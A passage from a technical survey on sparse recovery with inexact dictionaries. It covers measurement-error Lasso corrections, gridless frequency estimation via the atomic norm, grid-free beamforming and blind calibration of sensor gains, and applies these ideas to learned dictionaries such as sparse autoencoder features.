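In *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression*, Datta and Zou (2015) replace Ĝ, before minimising, with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. They measure distance by the largest difference between corresponding entries. In the example with one patient, the rows (0.75, 1) and (1, 0.75) both become (0.875, 0.875). The objective is then convex, so any fast Lasso program can minimise it, and the user need not choose a limit R.

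The repair can at most double the largest error in any entry. The matrix that Ĝ estimates, D*ᵀD*/d, also has no negative eigenvalues, so the repaired matrix is at least as close to Ĝ as D*ᵀD*/d is, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. Datta and Zou prove that CoCoLasso finds the right support and signs in large samples under nearly the same condition on the predictors' correlations as the Lasso with exact data. Their result requires that the sample size grow faster than k² log m and that the nonzero coefficients not be too small.

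They also correct cross-validation, which otherwise favours biased codes. In the one-predictor example, ordinary cross-validation scores each slope by how well it predicts from noisy recordings, so it selects 0.8 over 1. Their version computes the score from the repaired matrix of the held-out samples.

Datta and Zou tested both methods on 100 samples of 250 predictors with coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2 on three of them. The correlation between neighbouring predictors was 0.5, and the response noise had a standard deviation of 3. The table gives medians over 100 trials:

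| Error standard deviation | CoCoLasso: true / false predictors | Loh and Wainwright: true / false predictors | Squared error, CoCoLasso | Squared error, Loh and Wainwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 / 11 | 3 / 3 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| 1 | 3 / 11 | 2 / 1 | 5.57 | 6.07 |
| 1.25 | 3 / 10 | 2 / 0 | 7.94 | 8.36 |

Datta and Zou conclude that CoCoLasso is better than Loh and Wainwright's method. In recovering the support, however, CoCoLasso keeps all three true predictors but also about ten false ones, while Loh and Wainwright's method keeps few false ones but misses a true one at the higher error levels. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Datta and Zou chose the limit R by ordinary cross-validation and used corrected cross-validation only for CoCoLasso.

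### The best possible rate

The matrix uncertainty selector can use the same subtraction. Let V be the diagonal matrix of the predictors' error variances. At the true code, the average of Dᵀ(x − D z*)/d is −V z*, so adding V z inside the constraint removes the bias. This compensated selector needs a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows. Its error is at most a constant times

√(k log m/d) (‖z*‖₁ + 1)

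Belloni, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2014), in *Linear and Conic Programming Estimators in High-Dimensional Errors-in-variables Models*, improved the bound by replacing ‖z*‖₁ with the smaller ‖z*‖. For 25 equal coefficients, the ratio between the two norms is 5. Their conic estimator introduces an extra variable t that stands for the length of the code, and minimises

‖z‖₁ + λt subject to |Dᵀ(x − D z)/d + V z| ≤ at + c in every entry, and ‖z‖ ≤ t

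The tolerances a and c both shrink like √(log m/d). The problem is convex, and standard software solves it in polynomial time. The better bound holds when k is at most on the order of √(d/log m). For larger k, the estimator satisfies only the bound with ‖z*‖₁. The matrix uncertainty selectors are not convex in general, because the tolerance grows with ‖z‖₁. However, Belloni and colleagues show that under mild assumptions a single linear program computes the compensated selector.

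They also prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on any estimator's worst-case error. Up to a factor logarithmic in k, no estimator can improve on the conic estimator's rate over all k-sparse codes of a given length ‖z*‖. The lower bound also grows with ‖z*‖, so no estimator can avoid a worst-case error that grows with the length of the code. *Minimax rates of ℓ_p-losses for high-dimensional linear regression models* (2019) extends these limits to codes that are only approximately sparse, and leaves multiplicative measurement errors to further research.

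A rate does not specify the constants, which can be large. Belloni and colleagues simulated 300 samples of 50 predictors, five of them active with coefficient 1, with an error standard deviation of 0.45. The root-mean-square error was 0.417 for the Dantzig selector on the noisy predictors, 0.236 for the compensated selector and about 0.225 for the conic estimator. With the exact predictors, the Dantzig selector's error was 0.035. The best correction thus removed about half of the error but left more than six times the error obtained with exact predictors.

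### What the analyst must know

| Method | Required knowledge of the errors | Other inputs | Error bound with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix uncertainty selector | Largest possible entry | Bound on response noise | Stays proportional to γ |
| Loh and Wainwright | Covariance matrix | Limit on the code's size, penalty | Goes to zero |
| CoCoLasso | Covariance matrix | Penalty | Goes to zero |
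| Compensated selector | Variance for each predictor | Two tolerances | Goes to zero |
| Conic estimator | Variance for each predictor | Two tolerances, weight λ | Goes to zero at the best possible rate |

The last two methods assume that the errors of different predictors are uncorrelated. The methods that subtract a correction all need it to be the right size. In the one-predictor example, assuming an error variance of 0.15 instead of 0.25 gives a slope of 0.91, and assuming 0.35 gives 1.11.

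A single set of recordings may not be enough to estimate the variance of the measurement error. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the recorded predictor has variance 1.25. A true predictor with variance 1 and slope 1, recorded with error variance 0.25, produces the same distribution as an error-free predictor with slope 0.8 and a noisier response, so no sample size can distinguish the two. Datta and Zou also say that it is unclear how to estimate the error covariance from one dataset.

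Repeated measurements solve this problem. If an instrument records the same true value twice with independent errors of variance s², the difference has variance 2s², so half the average squared difference estimates s². Loh and Wainwright prove that their guarantee still holds if the analyst estimates the noise covariance from as many independent samples of pure noise as there are rows in the data, and they state that replicates give the same result. Missing data is easier to handle because the analyst can estimate the probability that an entry is missing by counting the gaps.

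Sørensen and colleagues studied gene activity in 144 kidney tumours, 53 of which had relapsed. The microarrays measured each gene with several probes, and the researchers used these as replicates to estimate each gene's error variance. Of 20,931 genes, they kept only the 1,857 whose error variance was less than half the variance between tumours, since little can be done for genes with much larger errors. The ordinary Lasso selected 22 genes. A corrected version for yes-or-no outcomes selected 10 or 11 over a wide range of settings. Nobody knows the true support, so the shorter list is not necessarily better.

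When no variance estimate exists, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov suggest trying many values of γ and choosing one where the number of selected predictors stops falling. Sørensen and colleagues mention a modified OMP by Chen and Caramanis, which finds the support without an estimate of the error, but only if the predictors are independent. Belloni and colleagues note that this method also needs k as an input and requires the coefficients to be sufficiently large.

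Recent work has not removed the need for outside information. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) review corrected ridge, Lasso and Dantzig methods in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*. They write that most researchers do not correct for measurement error even when they know about it, partly because they lack the information the corrections require. They conclude that the best method depends on the problem. *Rank-Based Sparse Regression in Principal Components Space under Measurement Error* (2026) aims to predict the response, not to identify the active predictors. Its method assumes that the signal is sparse in the data's principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and minimizes a loss based on the ranks of the residuals instead of their squares. This makes it much more stable than least squares when some errors are extreme.

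### Why the corrections do not carry over to learned dictionaries

The rows of a learned dictionary are the coordinates of the data vector, so their number is fixed. The subtraction works only if the errors average out against the true atoms over these rows, so that D*ᵀE is close to zero. In the two-atom example, D*ᵀE is not close to zero because the first atom's error, (−0.015, 0.174), points almost exactly along the second true atom. Even if the user knows EᵀE exactly, subtracting it changes the code for the observation (1, 0) from (1.015, −0.176) to (1.048, −0.182), so the false coefficient on the second atom grows slightly in magnitude.

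Errors in random directions come closer to the assumption. In 10,000 dimensions, a random error of 10 degrees has an inner product of only about 0.002 with any other atom, so the correction has few false atoms to remove. It also does not improve the coefficient of the perturbed atom. If that atom alone is active with coefficient 1, the correction changes the estimate from 0.985 to 1.016. It overshoots because scaling the learned atom to length 1 makes its error depend on the true atom.

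Replicates are also hard to obtain. A user can train a second dictionary and compare it with the first, but if both distort an atom in the same way, the comparison will not reveal that error.

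## Estimating frequencies without a fixed grid

A tone between two grid frequencies leaks into many bins because the dictionary does not contain its frequency. But the formula for a tone holds at every frequency, so a method can treat the frequency as an unknown. The simplest way is to keep the grid and let each atom's frequency shift slightly.

### A small offset for each atom

Let a(f) be the tone of length 1 that completes f cycles in the recording, with time counted from the middle of the recording. For a small offset β,

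a(f + β) ≈ a(f) + β a′(f)

where a′(f) is the derivative of the atom with respect to frequency. It is perpendicular to a(f) and has length 1.81. The whole signal is then approximately

x ≈ D z + D′p, with p_j = β_j z_j

where the columns of D′ are the derivatives. The user knows D and D′, so the dictionary error has only one unknown per atom. The table gives the error left when the nearest atom stands in for a tone of length 1, with and without the correct offset:

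| Distance from the grid frequency | Error without offset | Error with offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cell | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 cell | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 cell | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Halving the grid spacing roughly halves the first error and quarters the second. With four atoms per cell, the largest error falls from 0.23 to 0.03.

Yang and colleagues search for the code z and the offsets together by minimising ‖z‖₁, subject to a misfit of at most ε and offsets of at most r in magnitude. They first scale the derivative columns to length 1. Their guarantee depends on a restricted isometry constant of the combined matrix [D, D′], defined only over vectors (z, p) whose two halves are nonzero at the same positions, of which there are at most 2k. If this constant is below 1/(1 + √(2(1 + r²))), the error in the code is at most Cε. For a constant of 0.2, C is 8.48 when r = 0.01, 8.50 when r = 0.1 and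 11.0 when r = 1. Increasing r from 0.01 to 1, which allows an error as long as the atom, raises the bound by only 30 percent, whereas Herman and Strohmer's theorem for unstructured errors covers relative errors only up to 19 percent.

The product β_j z_j makes the problem non-convex unless all coefficients are positive. Yang and colleagues alternate between running basis pursuit with the offsets fixed and fitting the offsets with the code fixed. This may not reach the best solution, but their proof requires only that the code fit the data and have an ℓ1 norm no larger than the true code's. The algorithm found such a code in every one of more than 3,700 trials.

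In one simulation with random matrices, 200 atoms and ten active coefficients, the alternating method needed about 65 measurements to reach an error of 0.05. Basis pursuit needed 55 with the true dictionary, and 95 when it treated the derivatives as 200 extra atoms. With only the inexact dictionary, basis pursuit never reached that accuracy.

### Where the linear approximation breaks

For tones, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the error in the linear approximation acts as noise. This error grows with the magnitude of the code, so recovery is not exact even with noiseless sensors.

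The condition on [D, D′] also conflicts with the need for a fine grid. Two neighbouring atoms that each move half a cell towards the other end up at the same frequency, so [D, D′] maps their difference almost to zero. On the ordinary DFT grid, this alone makes the restricted isometry constant at least 0.82, while the theorem allows at most 0.34 for offsets of up to half a cell.

The conflict appears in Yang and colleagues' application, where they estimate the directions of two sources with a row of sensors. This is mathematically the same as estimating tones, because each direction produces a sinusoid along the row. They calculate that their condition requires at least 145 sensors for a grid of 90 directions. But with 145 sensors, the grid is coarser than the array's resolution, and for a source midway between two grid directions, the linear approximation's error is 126 percent of the length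 of the vector it approximates.

The method still worked with 30 sensors, where no guarantee applies. In 1,000 trials, every estimated direction was within half a grid cell of the true one, and most were much closer. Ordinary basis pursuit would need at least 360 grid directions to match that accuracy. In an example with 360 directions, it returned two nonzero coefficients around each source.

Tan, Yang and Nehorai (2013), in *Joint Sparse Recovery Method for Compressed Sensing with Structured Dictionary Mismatches*, make the problem convex for coefficients of any sign. They replace the ℓ1 norm with

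Σ √(z_j² + p_j²)

which encourages a coefficient and its offset term to vanish together. If the restricted isometry constant for such pairs is below 0.1907, the error is at most a constant times √k λ, where λ is proportional to the noise. The penalty alone does not keep an offset within its cell, however, and adding that limit leaves the problem convex only when the coefficients are positive.

A source near the midpoint of a cell remains ambiguous, because either neighbouring atom can move to it. With noise, the method usually returns both atoms. Tan and colleagues merge them by adding their amplitudes and averaging their positions. This is safe only because they assume real sources are more than one grid cell apart.

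### The atomic norm

The atomic norm removes the grid. It is the smallest total amplitude of any set of tones that adds up to the signal:

‖x‖_A = min Σ|c_k|, subject to x = Σ c_k a(f_k)

The atomic norm is the smallest total amplitude needed to build a signal from tones, using any number of tones at any frequencies. If the frequencies had to lie on a grid, this would be the ℓ1 norm that basis pursuit minimises. For 64 samples of a tone at 10.5 cycles, scaled to unit ℓ2 norm, the magnitudes of the coefficients on the DFT grid add up to 3.61. The atomic norm is 1, because one tone of amplitude 1 reproduces the signal and unit-norm atoms with a smaller total amplitude cannot.

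Searching over infinitely many frequencies looks hopeless, but for sinusoids the problem is equivalent to a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite (vᴴMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, where ᴴ denotes the conjugate transpose). Tang, Bhaskar, Shah and Recht prove this in *Compressed Sensing off the Grid*. With atoms of length 1, the programme is

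minimise ½(trace T + t), such that the matrix with rows (T, x) and (xᴴ, t) is positive semidefinite

where t is a number and T is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that each of its diagonals is constant.

Toeplitz matrices appear because entry (n, l) of a(f)a(f)ᴴ is exp(2πi f(n − l)/N)/N, which depends only on n − l. If x is a sum of tones with amplitudes |c_k|, then setting T = Σ|c_k| a(f_k)a(f_k)ᴴ and t = Σ|c_k| satisfies the constraint and gives an objective of Σ|c_k|. The programme's minimum is therefore no larger than the atomic norm.

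The other direction uses a classical theorem of Carathéodory and Toeplitz, by which every positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix is a sum of terms d_k a(f_k)a(f_k)ᴴ with d_k > 0. The constraint then forces x to be a combination of the same tones, with some coefficients w_k, and also forces (trace T) × t to be at least (Σ|w_k|)². An average is never smaller than the geometric mean, so

½(trace T + t) ≥ √(t × trace T) ≥ Σ|w_k| ≥ ‖x‖_A

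The two values are therefore equal. For 64 samples, one 65 by 65 matrix replaces the infinite list of candidate frequencies, and decomposing the optimal T gives the frequencies.

### A polynomial that certifies the answer

How can anyone know that no other set of tones has a smaller total amplitude? The proof uses a vector q and the function

Q(f) = a(f)ᴴq

which is a trigonometric polynomial with the entries of q as its coefficients, up to scaling. Suppose that at each true frequency Q(f_k) equals c_k/|c_k|, the sign or phase of that tone's coefficient, and that |Q(f)| is below 1 at every other frequency. Then q certifies that the true tones are the unique solution.

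To see why, take the real part of xᴴq. Expanding x in the true tones gives Σ|c_k|. Expanding it in any other set of tones, with coefficients c′_j and frequencies f′_j, gives at most Σ|c′_j||Q(f′_j)|, which is less than Σ|c′_j| if any f′_j is not a true frequency. The other set must therefore have a larger total amplitude.

For the single tone at 10.5 cycles, q = a(10.5) is a certificate. The magnitude of Q is then the leakage kernel, the same function that spreads the tone over 64 bins on a fixed grid. This kernel equals 1 at 10.5 and is smaller everywhere else, so the gridless answer is a single tone.

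The certificate also gives a practical way to locate the frequencies. A solver for the semidefinite programme also returns q, and the frequency estimates are the points where |Q| reaches 1. For an optimal q, |Q| can also reach 1 at false frequencies, but Tang, Bhaskar, Shah and Recht show that standard interior-point solvers avoid this whenever a valid certificate exists.

### How far apart the tones must be

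Some sets of tones have no certificate. If two neighbouring tones have opposite signs, Q must go from 1 to −1 between them without exceeding 1 in magnitude anywhere. Under that limit, a polynomial with N coefficients needs at least about one cell to make the drop. The two tones at 9.25 and 9.75 cycles, which linear prediction can separate, are only half a cell apart, so they have no certificate when their phases in the middle of the recording differ by more than about 90 degrees.

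Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, proved that a certificate exists if the tones are at least 2/f_c apart, where f_c is half the number of samples, rounded down. This separation is about four cells, or 3.7 if the coefficients are real. The theorem requires at least 257 samples. It holds for all amplitudes and phases, so it covers weak tones hidden by leakage from strong ones.

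*Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (Fernandez-Granda, 2015) reduced the separation that guarantees recovery to 1.26/f_c, or about 2.5 cells, for recordings of at least 2,001 samples. In its simulations with random signs, recovery began to fail at about two cells. *A Tight Converse to the Spectral Resolution Limit via Convex Programming* (Ferreira Da Costa and Dai, 2018) showed that the method can fail just below two cells. Its counterexample uses evenly spaced tones, about half as many as there are samples, with phases for which no certificate exists. Success between 2 and 2.5 cells is a conjecture, and *Two-Point Resolution in Spectral Super-Resolution* (2026) still cites 1.26/f_c as the guarantee.

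If all k tones have the same phase at some sample near the middle of the recording, no separation is necessary. A certificate is then, up to that common phase,

Q(f) = 1 − c Π sin²(π(f − f_k)/N)

for any c between 0 and 1, provided there are at least k samples on either side. It equals 1 at the true frequencies and stays between 0 and 1 elsewhere, however close together they are. Arbitrary signs create the difficulty because Q must then swing between different values.

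The separation limit for arbitrary signs is a limitation of the convex method, atomic norm minimisation. *Separation-Free Super-Resolution from Compressed Measurements is Possible* (2017) proves that this method needs some separation for continuous dictionaries in general. It also shows that completing a low-rank Hankel matrix, whose antidiagonals are constant, can recover tones that are arbitrarily close.

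However, noise limits every method. Two tones with amplitudes 1 and −1 that are a tenth of a cell apart nearly cancel, leaving a signal of length 0.18, and larger clusters can cancel almost completely. Fernandez-Granda gives an example of two signals with entirely different frequencies whose 2,001 samples are almost indistinguishable, even though the tones within each signal are at least 1.8 cells apart. *Towards a Theory of Stable Super-Resolution* (2024) studies a method that fits the frequencies directly. Without noise, the method recovers them with no minimum separation, but its sensitivity to noise depends on how close the sources are.

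### Recovery from a random subset of samples

If some samples are missing, the semidefinite programme can fill them in by minimising the atomic norm over all signals that agree with the observed samples. The certificate must have q = 0 at every missing sample, which leaves fewer coefficients for constructing Q.

Tang, Bhaskar, Shah and Recht prove that random sampling leaves enough of them. If the tones have independent random phases and are at least about four cells apart, then on the order of

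k log k log N

randomly chosen samples are enough to recover all N samples and all k frequencies exactly, with high probability. The theorem doesn't specify the constant.

The proof starts with a polynomial Q for the complete recording, built from copies of a narrow peak centred on each true frequency. The copies and their derivatives are weighted so that Q has the right value and a slope of zero at those frequencies. Deleting random coefficients perturbs Q, but only slightly on a closely spaced set of frequencies. Because there is a limit on how fast polynomials can change, the perturbation is also small at the frequencies in between.

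This proof depends on the overlap between the atoms that are actually present, not on restricted isometry. The sampling pattern also matters, because random samples spread over the full recording keep its resolution. Forty consecutive samples out of 256 would make the resolution cells 6.4 times as wide.

The authors compared the programme with basis pursuit in 1,920 experiments with 64 to 256 samples, of which the methods received a random subset. The medians were:

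| Method | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite programme | 0.0000000014 | 34 s |
| Basis pursuit, 4 atoms per cell | 0.012 | 12 s |
| Basis pursuit, 16 atoms per cell | 0.00077 | 20 s |
| Basis pursuit, 64 atoms per cell | 0.000047 | 70 s |

The finest grid took twice as long as the gridless method and was still far less accurate. In a separate test with random phases, some recoveries failed when the tones were barely more than one cell apart. When the tones were at least 1.5 cells apart, the gridless method succeeded almost up to the limit of one tone for every two samples. Random phases are therefore easier than the worst case, which needs a separation of two cells.

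### What the Lasso does on a very fine grid

A fine grid gives good approximations of the signal, but the Lasso's support generally does not become correct as the grid becomes finer and the noise smaller. Duval and Peyré (2015) prove this in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* for spikes seen through a smooth blur, which includes the frequency problem if each tone counts as a spike on the frequency axis. At low noise, the Lasso returns each spike as two neighbouring ones with the same sign, even if the true spike lies exactly on the grid.

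The penalty λ explains the second spike. Without a grid, the Lasso shrinks the amplitudes and also shifts the frequencies slightly, because each tone's leakage affects the fit of the others. For example, if two tones of amplitude 1 are 2.5 cells apart and in phase in the middle of the recording, a penalty of λ = 0.1 moves each estimated frequency about 0.002 of a cell towards the other. Atoms on a grid cannot move, so if the grid is fine enough, the Lasso approximates the shift by giving some weight to the neighbouring atom.

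Reducing λ weakens the false neighbour proportionally but does not remove it. Duval and Peyré show that which side it appears on depends on the positions and signs of the true spikes and stays the same as the grid is refined. Their low-noise regime requires λ to shrink at least in proportion to the grid spacing.

First-order offsets do not solve the problem. Duval and Peyré also analysed continuous basis pursuit, which combines the Lasso with bounded offsets for positive spikes, and found that it again returns pairs of spikes. One spike moves to a position inside its cell, and the other sits on the boundary between two cells. This pattern appears only when the noise is much lower, with λ on the order of the cube of the grid spacing.

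These false atoms are close to true ones, so merging neighbours often repairs the support. But merging requires a minimum distance between real spikes, as in Tan and colleagues' method. Without merging, the number of nonzero coefficients is about twice the number of tones.

### Noise

With noisy data, the gridless counterpart of the Lasso minimises

½‖x − y‖² + λ‖y‖_A

over all signals y. Duval and Peyré cite an earlier result of their own that under a suitable condition this returns the right number of spikes at low noise, with errors in position and amplitude proportional to the noise. The frequencies are no longer exact, since even a tiny amount of noise can shift a continuous parameter.

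Candès and Fernandez-Granda give an error rate for signals on a fine grid with F atoms per cell. If the tones are at least four cells apart and the noise has size δ, the absolute errors of all the coefficients add up to at most

C₀F²δ

for some constant C₀. Going from F = 4 to F = 20 therefore multiplies the bound by 25. One reason is that placing a tone one grid point too far to the left counts as a full error however small the step. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012) extends the quadratic rate to spikes at arbitrary positions. There, F measures how much finer the resolution of the estimate is than that of the data.

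In simulations in *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (2019), atomic norm denoising came close to the Cramér–Rao bound at much higher noise levels than two classical methods, linear prediction and a version of MUSIC. The survey describes the performance of atomic norm denoising as near-optimal when the tones are a few Rayleigh lengths apart.

Recent work extends the method to other signals and tries to make it easier to use:

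- *Near-Field Channel Estimation and Joint Angle-Range Recovery in XL-MIMO Systems* (2025) applies it to very large antenna arrays, where a nearby transmitter's signal depends on its distance as well as its direction. The error bound for Gaussian noise is as tight as the standard one for tones.
- *Line Spectral Estimation Using a G-Filter* (2026) first passes the data through a bank of filters. The method estimates the number of tones automatically, which linear prediction requires as an input.
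- *SR-ANM* (2026) proposes a square-root version for finding directions in noise. Square-root versions of the Lasso penalise the length of the residual instead of its square, so a good λ does not depend on the noise level.

### Solvers that move the atoms

Semidefinite programmes become slow for long recordings because the matrix has about N² entries. Greedy methods avoid this matrix by keeping a short list of tones. Continuous OMP works like ordinary OMP but searches all frequencies for the largest correlation, usually by finding the best point on a grid and improving it with a local search. For a single tone at 10.5 cycles, the first frequency it picks is exact.

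The algorithm must also adjust the atoms' frequencies after selecting them, because two close tones can make the first selection wrong. Suppose tones at 9.25 and 9.75 cycles both have amplitude 1 and are in phase in the middle of the recording. Their sum correlates most strongly with a tone at 9.5, where the inner product is 1.80, compared with 1.64 at either true frequency. OMP therefore picks 9.5 first and never removes it. The norm of the residual is then less than 10 percent of the signal's, so a loose stopping rule would end the search with one wrong tone instead of two correct ones.

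Sliding Frank–Wolfe adds the missing step. In each round, it

1. adds the frequency at which the residual has the largest correlation,
2. adjusts the amplitudes of all chosen tones by solving a small Lasso problem, and
3. moves all frequencies and amplitudes together to reduce the objective further.

In the example, the third step can move the tone at 9.5 towards one of the true frequencies once a second tone is available to represent the other. The method minimizes the gridless Lasso objective, which is convex when written in terms of all possible tones. This convexity provides a stopping test that OMP lacks, because the current solution is optimal if no frequency's correlation with the residual exceeds λ. The third step is a non-convex local search, but it only has to improve the solution. Perturbed OMP also moves its chosen atoms but has no such test.

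Nichols starts from a full grid instead. His search alternates between solving a Lasso problem with the frequencies fixed and adjusting the frequency of each atom that has a large coefficient, keeping it within that atom's cell. Unlike the first-order model, it uses the exact formula for a tone at each trial frequency, so it has no Taylor error. If the starting grid has at least 1.5 atoms per cell and the tones are at least one grid spacing apart, each frequency search is convex.

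In a test with 128 random samples out of 256, the semidefinite programme was the most accurate method but took about two minutes. The alternating search was much faster and nearly as accurate. But for a tone near the boundary between two cells, it sometimes moved two atoms to the same frequency and split the amplitude between them.

### Finding the direction of a sound

*Grid-free compressive beamforming* (Xenaki and Gerstoft, 2015) applies the atomic norm to underwater sound. Beamforming combines the signals of several sensors to find the direction of a source. The paper first illustrates the problem a fixed grid causes by simulating two sources and eight sensors half a wavelength apart, with noise at a tenth of the signal's level. The first source is at 0 degrees and the second is at 15 or 17 degrees. On a grid with 5-degree steps, compressed sensing works when the second source is at 15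 degrees but degrades when it is at 17, between two grid directions.

Their gridless method computes the certificate directly by finding the vector q that aligns best with the measurements while keeping |Q| at or below 1 in every direction. The sources lie in the directions where |Q| equals 1, which the method finds from the roots of the polynomial 1 − |Q|² on the unit circle. With eight sensors, this polynomial has degree 14. The search for q involves about 40 unknowns, regardless of how precisely the user wants to know the directions.

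Xenaki and Gerstoft then processed recordings from an array towed by a ship through the northeast Pacific. They report high-resolution results from single snapshots, each a set of simultaneous sensor readings. Classical methods that find directions from polynomial roots need many snapshots, evenly spaced sensors and sources with unrelated signals. The gridless method needs none of these, which is useful when sources move. The experiment supports using the method at sea but does not support the exact recovery theorems, which assume noiseless data and many sensors.

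### A formula for the atoms

All these methods need a formula that gives the atom for every value of its parameter. The first-order model needs the derivative of each atom, and the moving solvers need the atom at any trial frequency. The semidefinite programme also needs the Toeplitz structure that sinusoids have and most other atoms lack.

Yang and colleagues compare their problem with dictionary learning, where the atoms usually have no known structure and the user needs many observations to estimate them. They point out that a single observation can be enough to correct the dictionary when the structure is known.

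The features that a sparse autoencoder learns have no such formula. Each atom is a list of numbers from training, with no frequency to adjust and no derivative to give the likely direction of its error. In 512 dimensions, an error in an atom's direction has 511 unknown components instead of one.

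## A sensor array with unknown gains

An off-grid frequency changes one atom, but a badly calibrated sensor changes every atom at once. Take an array of d microphones, each of which multiplies its reading by an unknown gain that drifts with temperature. If A is the dictionary of the perfectly calibrated array, a snapshot with one reading from each microphone gives the vector

x = diag(g) A z

where g holds the d gains, and diag(g) multiplies the first row of A by the first gain, the second row by the second gain, and so on. The true dictionary is diag(g)A, while the user supplies A. With 64 microphones and 180 candidate directions, the dictionary error E has 11,520 entries but only 64 unknowns. Blind calibration estimates the gains together with the codes, without known test signals.

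### What the readings can determine

Doubling every gain and halving the code leaves the readings unchanged, so no method can recover the overall scale without outside information. This ambiguity is usually harmless because it does not affect the support.

A single snapshot with unrestricted gains gives almost no information about the support either. Any code z for which A z has no zero entry fits the data exactly if each gain is set to the sensor's reading divided by the matching entry of A z. Even a single atom can therefore fit any snapshot, as long as the atom has no zero entries.

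More snapshots help if the gains stay the same while the code changes. With L snapshots there are dL readings, and the unknowns are kL coefficients and d gains, minus one for the scale. The readings are at least as numerous as the unknowns if

L ≥ (d − 1)/(d − k)

With 64 sensors and 5 active atoms, two snapshots give 128 readings for 73 unknowns. This count is optimistic because it assumes the active atoms are known.

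### Solving for the inverse gains

The unknown gains multiply the unknown codes, so fitting both together is a non-convex problem. Gribonval, Chardon and Daudet (2011), in *Blind calibration for compressed sensing by convex optimization*, avoid the product by solving for the inverse gains τ_i = 1/g_i. For sensor i and snapshot ℓ, the model becomes

τ_i x_iℓ = (A z_ℓ)_i

which is linear in the unknowns. Setting everything to zero would satisfy these equations, so they also require the inverse gains to add up to d. Among all remaining solutions, they choose the one whose codes have the smallest total ℓ1 norm. This is a convex problem.

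Suppose two sensors with gains of 1 and 2 measure signals built from the three-atom dictionary in the plane. The first snapshot contains only atom 1 and the second only atom 2, each with coefficient 1, so the readings are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.732). If the user ignores the gains, basis pursuit codes the second snapshot as (0, 1.5, 0.5), which wrongly includes atom 3.

To calibrate, let τ be the first inverse gain, so that the second is 2 − τ. The first snapshot's code has ℓ1 norm τ, and the second's has ℓ1 norm 4 − 2τ for τ up to 4/3 and 2 − τ/2 beyond that. The sum of the two norms falls until τ = 4/3 and rises afterwards, so the estimated gains are 0.75 and 1.5. Their ratio is correct, and each code has a single active atom with coefficient 4/3.

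The method can also fail. If the first snapshot were three times as strong, the total would be smallest at τ = 0, which means ignoring the first sensor. Varied snapshots make this less likely, but Gribonval and colleagues do not prove how many are enough.

The experiments used random Gaussian matrices with 100 atoms, with 50 trials per setting. The logarithms of the gains had standard deviation σ. The performance of basis pursuit without calibration barely dropped at σ = 0.03. At σ = 0.1, where gains are typically off by about 10 percent, it solved far fewer problems, and at σ = 0.3 it solved none. With 21 snapshots, the calibrated method still worked at σ = 1, where a typical gain is off by a factor of 2.7. But for σ of 0.01 or less and few snapshots, ignoring the gains worked better than estimating them, because calibration adds unknowns.

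A trial counted as successful if the correlation between the true and estimated codes exceeded 0.995. That threshold allows an error of about 10 percent of the code's norm, so the estimated code in a successful trial could still include weak false atoms.

In *Convex Optimization Approaches for Blind Sensor Calibration using Sparsity*, Bilen, Puy and colleagues (2013) found that the number of snapshots need not grow with the size of the problem. With moderate gain errors, 0.8 sensors per atom and one active atom for every five sensors, four snapshots were enough in 97 of 100 trials, whether the dictionary had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 atoms.

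They also note that a large enough array does not need sparsity at all. The mL coefficients and d inverse gains must satisfy dL + 1 linear equations, so ordinary linear algebra can solve the problem if

d ≥ (mL − 1)/(L − 1)

For 100 atoms and five snapshots, this requires 125 sensors.

### Unknown phases

For waves, a gain is a complex number whose phase represents a delay at the sensor. In Bilen and colleagues' experiments, the inverse-gain method worked when the phases were spread over two-thirds of the circle. When they covered the whole circle, it failed unless the array was large enough for linear algebra alone to solve the problem. The constraint on the sum of the inverse gains is probably the reason. Random phases nearly cancel in that sum, so the true solution must be scaled up to satisfy the constraint, which increases its ℓ1 norm.

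If only the phases are unknown, multiplying a sensor's reading in one snapshot by the complex conjugate of its reading in another cancels them, because both readings carry the same unknown phase. The result is quadratic in the codes but linear in the matrix of all pairwise products of coefficients. Bilen and colleagues search for a positive semidefinite matrix that fits the multiplied readings and has the smallest sum of absolute entries. The matrix's leading eigenvector then gives the codes.

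With one snapshot, only the magnitudes of the readings are informative, and the task becomes phase retrieval. In simulations with 100 atoms, adding snapshots improved recovery up to about six, but ten were no better. The matrix grows quickly, reaching a million entries for ten snapshots. Another version multiplies readings only within a snapshot and between successive snapshots, which replaces the large matrix with ten of 40,000 entries each, and it performed almost as well.

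Combining the two tricks handles unknown amplitudes and phases together, but none of these methods worked with fully random phases unless the codes were quite sparse. All the experiments were noiseless.

### One snapshot and a few gain parameters

Sometimes only one snapshot is available, but the gains vary smoothly along the array. The user can then write g = B h, where B is a known matrix with q columns and h holds q unknown numbers. Ling and Strohmer (2015), in *Self-Calibration and Biconvex Compressive Sensing*, proposed a convex method for this case called SparseLift. Each reading is a weighted sum of products of the two sets of unknowns:

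x_i = Σ_j Σ_l B_ij A_il h_j z_l

Lifting treats each product h_j z_l as a separate unknown. The products form a matrix X = h zᵀ with q rows and m columns, and the readings are linear in X. At most qk entries of X are nonzero, so SparseLift minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries, subject to X being consistent with the readings. The leading singular vectors of the solution give h and z, up to the usual scale factor.

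Suppose sensor i has gain h₁ + h₂t_i, where t_i is its position. SparseLift runs basis pursuit with the enlarged dictionary [A, diag(t)A], whose code is (h₁z, h₂z). It does not use the fact that the two halves of the true code are proportional. Minimising a matrix's singular values would favour proportional rows, but by itself needs on the order of m + q measurements. Ling and Strohmer cite a result that combining the two penalties cannot improve on the better one alone by more than a constant factor.

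They prove that SparseLift recovers X exactly, with high probability, if A is a random Gaussian matrix and the number of sensors satisfies

d/log² d ≥ C μ² q k log(qm)

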